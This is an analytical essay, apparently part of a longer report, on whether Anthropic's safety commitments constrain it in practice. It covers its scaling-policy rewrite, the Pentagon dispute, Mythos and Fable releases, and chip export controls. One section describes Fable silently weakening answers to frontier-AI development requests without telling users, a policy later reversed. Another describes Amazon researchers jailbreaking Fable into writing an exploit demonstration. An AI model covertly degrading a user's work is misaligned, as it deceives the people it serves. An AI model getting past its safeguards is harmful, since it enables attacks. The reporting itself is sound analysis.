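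The announcement came nine days before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Companies' legal duty not to mislead investors about their risks explains the disclosure better than a plan to use danger as advertising does. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, where a company would normally advertise. The disclosure could still have helped the share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the original prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, so investors could have taken the news as a sign of success.

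As a result, Anthropic had to change very little. Once it meets the threshold, an outside reviewer must examine any risk report that it heavily redacts for the public. It also plans ambitious security research, closer testing of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by staff or AI systems. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications". It would have to delay its models only if it was clearly ahead of its rivals or if they had stronger safeguards, and neither is clearly true. On November 30, Anthropic announced a pretraining delay of at least six weeks, but the policy's text doesn't appear to have required it.

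The 2025 version would have been much harder to comply with. It too had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined somewhat differently, and reaching it called for safeguards stronger than ASL-3. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If it had made the same finding under those rules, it would have had to show that the stronger safeguards were ready, stop, argue that a reckless rival justified lowering them, or rewrite the policy during a share sale. It had actually rewritten the policy less than nine months earlier. Two weeks before that rewrite, it had acknowledged that ruling out the lower of its two research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult".

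### The price of rewriting a promise

Apart from the footnote about insiders, Anthropic mostly kept its ASL-3 promise, though it could have rewritten it. This is a counterexample to critics' conclusion that a promise doesn't constrain a company that can rewrite it. A company in this position will tend to keep a promise as long as doing so is less of a burden than the embarrassment of withdrawing it. By Anthropic's own account, the ASL-3 safeguards were manageable but the higher levels might not have been, and it withdrew its promise about those levels.

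How strongly such a promise constrains a company therefore depends on how much the company would lose by withdrawing it, and the February rewrite seems to have done Anthropic little harm that investors cared about. The rewrite drew hostile coverage and became one of the charges in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Some recruits may have gone elsewhere, though outsiders can't tell. But nine months later the company completed a record share offering.

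The law probably didn't make it much harder for Anthropic to weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with laws such as California's. According to Calvin, that framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Anthropic can therefore weaken the policy without necessarily weakening anything a state could enforce.

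People inside the company could make a retreat harder, and Anthropic has both strengthened and weakened their position since February. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 of its more than 5,000 employees, while the others get a version with some redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of the information, which are sensible reasons for a company worried about theft, but the change means that fewer employees can compare its public statements with the unredacted reports.

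Future retreats may also be harder to spot. The 2023 policy was specific enough that anyone could see which commitments Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. Under the current policy, Anthropic could miss a goal on its roadmap, or accept a weak argument that a model is safe, without having to change the policy's text.

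## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic's weakened scaling policy took effect, Dario Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Hegseth had said that other suppliers did not object to this. Two days after the meeting, Anthropic alone refused, even though it had just withdrawn its promise to pause development unilaterally.

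### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers, and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

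On military systems, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and couldn't see what users asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction before Claude could join a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two, so the Pentagon had already loosened Anthropic's terms considerably before the dispute became public. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. In January Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

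### The ultimatum

At the February meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He still gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

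In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called these threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans even where it was legal. He noted that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He did not object in principle to autonomous weapons, which he thought might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable to control them. He offered to help the Pentagon improve that reliability or move to another supplier.

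The Pentagon had sent what officials called its "best and final offer" the night before, according to Common Dreams. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that they were "very close".

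### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation has a serious argument behind it, since voters can remove a government that misuses its army but not a company's chief executive, and commanders can't easily plan around the moral views of every supplier. The Pentagon also argued that existing law and military policy made Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

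Michael added two complaints about how the restrictions would work in practice. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Media reports connected this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

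The argument about accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei accepted its right to do so. But it doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law permits too much, and an "any lawful use" clause doesn't address that. The two clauses should have restricted the Pentagon little if it wanted neither of the prohibited uses, but someone would have had to decide what counted as "surveillance" or "autonomous", and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to have any say in that.

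### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation and the wider bans on March 26, and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March 2, and Michael wrote his four-page justification only after Hegseth had announced his decision. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

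In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, and upheld it two to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains why the courts could reach different results. The law in Lin's case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the appeals case, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic can't alter a model the military has already installed, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The judges thought the Pentagon couldn't be expected to use old versions forever.

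The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which matters for the claim that companies use warnings as advertising. If Lin is right, Anthropic's public statements about the dangers of AI brought severe penalties, so as advertising, they did the company serious harm. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years before the government acted, which supports this finding. But the finding could make things worse for safety advocates at other companies, because any supplier that insists on a restriction might receive the same label. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson gave a similar warning about whichever company replaced Anthropic.

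On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

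### What Anthropic lost and gained

The $200 million agreement was the smaller part of what Anthropic risked. The company told Lin's court that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it had to prove harm in the lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. If executives had seen even a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion, that would have added $200 million to the expected cost of refusing, as much as the agreement's maximum value.

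The losses Anthropic has documented are much smaller. Several agencies, including the Treasury, cut off Claude within days. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and some investors raised similar concerns.

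Lin's injunction then limited the damage. *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, from AM 590 The Answer, reported that the administration removed the labels she had ruled against and allowed government staff and contractors to keep using Claude. It is unclear how much of the $200 million Anthropic has lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government later argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

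The September ruling made the larger losses more likely again. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The legal fees for two federal cases are probably trivial next to those losses.

Support for Anthropic emerged within about a week of its lawsuits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, as did retired military officers, former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. A good reputation among rivals' staff could help Anthropic recruit, though signing a brief doesn't show that someone wants to work there. By April the company was again discussing cooperation with the White House, this time on its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. In June, however, the White House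 shut down Anthropic's flagship models for a time. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) places the shutdown at the end of six months of warnings from the company.

Anthropic's valuation also rose after the refusal, and the government cited this as evidence that the company had not suffered. Lin answered that her injunction had prevented the harm. The increase is weak evidence that the refusal was good business, because a stronger model would have attracted investors anyway.

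### Whether military use changed

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer reported that both OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to staff, which The Information later published, Amodei called this "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about the matter as lies.

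Amodei was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight. In principle, a technical safeguard that blocks prohibited requests could do more than Anthropic's clauses, which depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, but it might provoke the same objection. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that, as the judges noted, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

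There is no public evidence that the Pentagon gave up a weapon or a surveillance programme because Anthropic refused. The Pentagon denied wanting either, and it had other suppliers. Claude stayed on military systems during a transition of up to six months, and Amodei had promised to keep it available for as long as the Pentagon needed. The refusal therefore seems to have partly changed who supplied the military, but not what the military did with AI.

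The dispute gives some support to Amodei's argument that a leading developer has more influence. The government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after designating the company a risk, and later sought access to Mythos. It would have had less reason to do so if Anthropic's models had been easy to replace. But Hegseth preferred losing Claude to accepting two restrictions, even though his department said it didn't want to use Claude in the ways they restricted.

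### Selling a model and building one

The refusal limited how one customer could use Claude, but not what Anthropic built. The company kept training more capable models, and it had offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable. By refusing, Anthropic risked a large but limited amount of revenue and kept its researchers, chips and place at the frontier. A long pause in training would have put that place at risk too. This may be why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, even though a less careful rival could step in either way. The case is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a great deal of money for a principle, but weak evidence that they would stop building a dangerous model.

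Commercial interest alone would probably have led Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, as OpenAI and xAI did. Hegseth dismissed the refusal as "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. Anthropic did argue its case in public, but it had kept the same two restrictions for about two years, and Amodei had defended them in private emails before most of the press coverage. Hegseth had also stated the penalties two days before the refusal, so Anthropic knew what it was risking, although it might have suspected a bluff. The refusal is therefore fairly convincing evidence that Anthropic was committed to the restrictions.

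Amodei and his colleagues decided to refuse without any law, regulator or outside campaigner forcing them to. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Employees who had joined for that purpose might have left if Amodei had given in, which would have harmed the company more than accepting the terms appeared to. The court record doesn't show whether he considered this.

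## Models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic limited what one customer could do with its models. Developers have also kept whole models from the public because they feared misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Critics dismissed both decisions as publicity.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and estimated that it wrote reasonable passages on familiar subjects about half the time. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called this an "experiment in responsible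 disclosure". It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. Three of the announcement's seven signatories, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but took no position on whether it should have withheld the model.

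OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model, although its research partners had shown that misuse was possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, which had been publicly available since August. If OpenAI's fears were right, some misuse should probably have appeared by November, but three months is a short time and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

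The delay didn't keep the technology scarce for long. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. But Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar staged releases, so OpenAI had some influence on how others published.

OpenAI gave up very little by withholding GPT-2, because it had no plans to sell the model. The attention probably helped the company, which was recruiting and about to raise capital, and the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. An insincere company could easily have made the same decision, so the episode is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

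### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had far more revenue at stake on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tools had tested five million times.

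Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had similar models, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits in total and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

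On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

### How dangerous the model was

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Marcus quoted someone who objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

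Outside tests have partly answered this. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, was two or three months ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute also judged Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models, but it could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported.

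It is less clear how much Mythos improved the search for flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

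Anthropic's announcement emphasised the thousands of software flaws Mythos had found, although the evidence of a leap is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Epoch AI still concluded that the danger was more than hype, and that wide access to such a model would probably force software companies to repair flaws much faster. This is a good answer to people who thought Anthropic had invented the danger, but it doesn't show why Anthropic publicised it.

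### The public version

On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations. Mythos 5 was a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. Fable's classifiers look for dangerous requests on subjects such as hacking and biology, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's early data, Fable handled at least 95% of sessions without this substitution. Anthropic also limited Fable's help with AI research, which caused a separate dispute.

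Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only a week after writing that general access would require highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Yet its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic may have meant that the safeguards weren't finished. Even so, few readers of the earlier post would have expected a public release so soon.

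### What the delay cost Anthropic

If Anthropic was using danger as advertising, we should expect it to have held Mythos back only while doing so did little harm to its business. Nine weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic kept some of the commercial benefits of a launch. It gave some of the world's largest technology companies an early trial, then planned to charge them two and a half times what it later charged for Fable. It also sold a related product, Claude Security, which uses publicly available Claude models to scan customers' code for flaws.

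The credits were less generous than they looked, because Anthropic valued them at its own prices. In June, it charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for its newer models. At those prices, the usage that $100 million bought in April would have cost $40 million, and Anthropic presumably spent less than that to provide it.

A shortage of computing power would have further reduced what the delay cost Anthropic. When Fable returned in July after the government shutdown, Anthropic at first let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge inferred that the company was short of chips. The July cap is weak evidence about supply in April, but if chips were just as scarce then, Anthropic could have used them to serve its other models and would have lost only the extra revenue Mythos could have earned on the same chips.

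Anthropic filed confidentially for a public listing in early June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Investors would have liked to hear that Anthropic had a model too powerful to release, but also to see revenue from that model. The planned share sale might therefore help explain why Anthropic publicised Mythos in April, or why it released Fable in June, but the timing alone doesn't establish either.

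Anthropic's treatment of Fable is harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before launch, and deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which it said "carries real costs for us with customers". Measures like these annoy paying users and attract little good publicity. They still served Anthropic's interests to some extent, because a wave of attacks using Claude could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions.

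The restriction on Mythos was probably a real but modest constraint. A company that cared only about money might well have given its biggest customers an early trial, but it would have had less reason to make everyone else wait while it built such strict filters. The decision seems to have come from Anthropic's own leaders and staff, since no regulator had publicly asked for it.

Internal records could distinguish between the possible motives. Data on chip use in April and May would show whether Anthropic had the capacity to serve the public. Dated launch plans would show whether it was waiting for the safeguards to pass their tests or had chosen a date to suit the share sale. Without those records, outsiders can watch what Anthropic does when delay is more expensive because it has spare chips, rivals sell equally capable models and no select group is paying for access. Its decision in November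 to pause the general release of new frontier models may become such a case.

### The June withdrawal

Three days after Fable's launch, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both new models. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, had been testing Fable. The researchers found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told officials about this on the night of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

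At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an order under export control law to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. Every model it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It called Amazon's method a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a class of dangerous behaviours. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because no developer could prevent every such jailbreak.

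According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to do anything, but a source close to the company denied this. Officials had already threatened export controls once, when they learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

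Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again after the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called the order "cartoonish" either way. Hostility probably isn't the whole explanation, because officials soon put pressure on OpenAI as well. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

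### Losing control of a warning

Other critics blamed Anthropic's own publicity. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Girnus has a point. Anthropic had told the public that the model underneath Fable could do serious damage without safeguards, so any report of a way past them was likely to alarm officials, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was.

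Amodei had also used Mythos to argue for government action. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become strategically important. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, after a qualified third party had tested it and with protections against political favouritism. The government reversed a release that month, but without a public process of that kind.

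Anthropic's warnings contributed to the shutdown but did not cause it by themselves. Officials had known about Mythos for months, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials did not object when the company notified them several times of Fable's launch. They acted after Amazon and the other companies called. But Anthropic's warnings were much of the reason those calls were persuasive, and the company then had to convince officials that a model it had described as exceptionally dangerous was safe enough to sell.

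As advertising, this was expensive. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best models, frustrated its customers and gave investors a reason to doubt that it could keep selling its strongest products, all within weeks of filing to go public. Its executives may not have foreseen any of this in April, so the losses are weak evidence of why they issued the warning. But the next developer now knows that the government might act on what it says. This could discourage exaggeration, but it could also discourage honest warnings, because a company with a dangerous model might describe it as ordinary to avoid trouble.

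### Government testing before release

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic was right that the technique was harmless, customers got a less useful product with little gain in safety.

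Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them. It began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The scale would rate each jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Officials could use such a scale to decide consistently when a jailbreak justifies a recall, which nobody could do in June.

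Developers' cooperation with government testing is voluntary in principle. President Trump's executive order of June 2 planned a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Just Security explains. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

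Safety advocates had long wanted governments to test models before release, and Anthropic's evidence about Mythos helped persuade officials that such testing mattered. But the advocates did not control the result. The June order delayed the sale of two finished models, and nothing suggests it slowed the training of new ones.

The order also doesn't look like regulatory capture by Anthropic, since Anthropic was its first target. OpenAI might have gained from a rival's absence, but it soon had to limit its own release and said that such government access should not become "the long-term default". Large developers may still benefit from the testing framework, but outsiders can't check whether it favours them until it is published.

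## Safety measures that also hinder rivals

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with hacking and biology, but also with building competing AI models. A company would do this if it feared reckless AI development or if it simply wanted to stay ahead. Either motive could also explain why Anthropic has promoted two policies in Washington: controls on selling advanced chips to China and an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety. Supporting such measures is weak evidence of a company's motives, so any better evidence has to come from the details.

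### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic described the limits in Fable's 319-page system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. The limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that run pretraining. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

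The launch announcement did not mention any of this. It listed three subjects that Fable's classifiers covered: hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). It also promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent them to a weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, posted online the next day, called the omission "quite misleading".

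Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. In its *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards. It had raised this concern before the launch, in a February risk report. In the same report, however, it wrote that it wasn't obvious whether faster AI development increased or reduced the overall risk. It also listed other ways it might be speeding up rivals, such as attracting investment by showing that AI is profitable. Anthropic restricted the help that Fable gave competitors while continuing to grow its own business.

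Dean Ball, then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so AI would keep advancing while power became more concentrated. Safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic also complained, because much of their work resembles frontier development and they could not tell whether Fable's hidden limits would undermine it.

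On June 18, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball would lead a new team working on OpenAI's AI policy and internal governance. OpenAI is one of the rivals that the limits would have hindered, and Ball may already have been discussing the job when he criticised the limits. But he based his argument on a public document, and he also criticised the government's order against Anthropic's models.

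Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company began sending flagged requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. Its statement, which Willison quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so a robust one takes longer to build. Anthropic said hidden limits could be narrower, which let it launch quickly with few false alarms. This is plausible, but Anthropic had used visible safeguards from the start against biological weapons, where evasion would be much worse, and launching quickly is mainly a commercial aim.

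The outcry changed how openly Anthropic applied the restriction but did not end it. Commercial interest could explain the retreat, since customers don't want to pay for a tool that may be secretly working against them. It could also explain the restriction, because Anthropic gave up a small share of its traffic to hinder competitors. Anthropic had hindered a competitor before, when it curtailed xAI's use of its models through Cursor, a coding tool (*AI Neutrality*, 2026).

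*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an online review of the system card, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models even if its reasons are partly competitive. That is right, but the competitive reasons make the refusal weak evidence that safety advocates constrain Anthropic. Anthropic itself calls its limits on such help "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the revised card.

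### Chips for China

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was especially worried about rivals in China. Export controls on chips are a more direct way to slow them. Amodei says Anthropic and other safety advocates have promoted these controls for several years. In November 2026 he backed three bills on the subject, which Mowshowitz lists as the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts.

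The security argument is that developers need enormous numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and American companies design the best ones. With fewer of these chips, China's army and security services would get powerful AI later. Amodei also uses this argument to answer people who say America can't slow down because China would catch up. He argues that if China is short of chips, American developers can spend more time on safety and still keep their lead.

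The controls might also slow some developers who do little safety testing. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release between July 2025 and June 2026. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results.

American frontier developers gain from the controls whether or not the security argument is right. They face weaker competition and can buy chips that would otherwise have gone to China, which matters to a company short of computing power, as Anthropic appears to have been in July. Chinese developers lose, and so do businesses elsewhere that would have used their cheap models.

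Export controls on chips deprive Nvidia of customers in China, one of the world's largest markets. Nvidia has argued that the controls push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, which then improve faster. If so, the delay the controls cause will shrink each year. Nvidia's financial interest is at least as obvious as Anthropic's, so comparing motives won't settle who is right. It matters much more how quickly Chinese chipmakers are catching up, and whether they would have done so without the controls.

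Lobbying for chip controls would be a poor way for Anthropic to beat its closest competitors, because OpenAI and Google benefit just as much. But Anthropic gives up little by lobbying, so doing it is also weak evidence of sincerity. How American developers use a longer lead over China would be better evidence. Anthropic's own scaling policy would not necessarily make it wait, since it could be far ahead of every Chinese developer and still level with OpenAI.

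### Why an agreement to wait can look like a cartel

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government to mediate between developers or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, as they would by agreeing to slow down.

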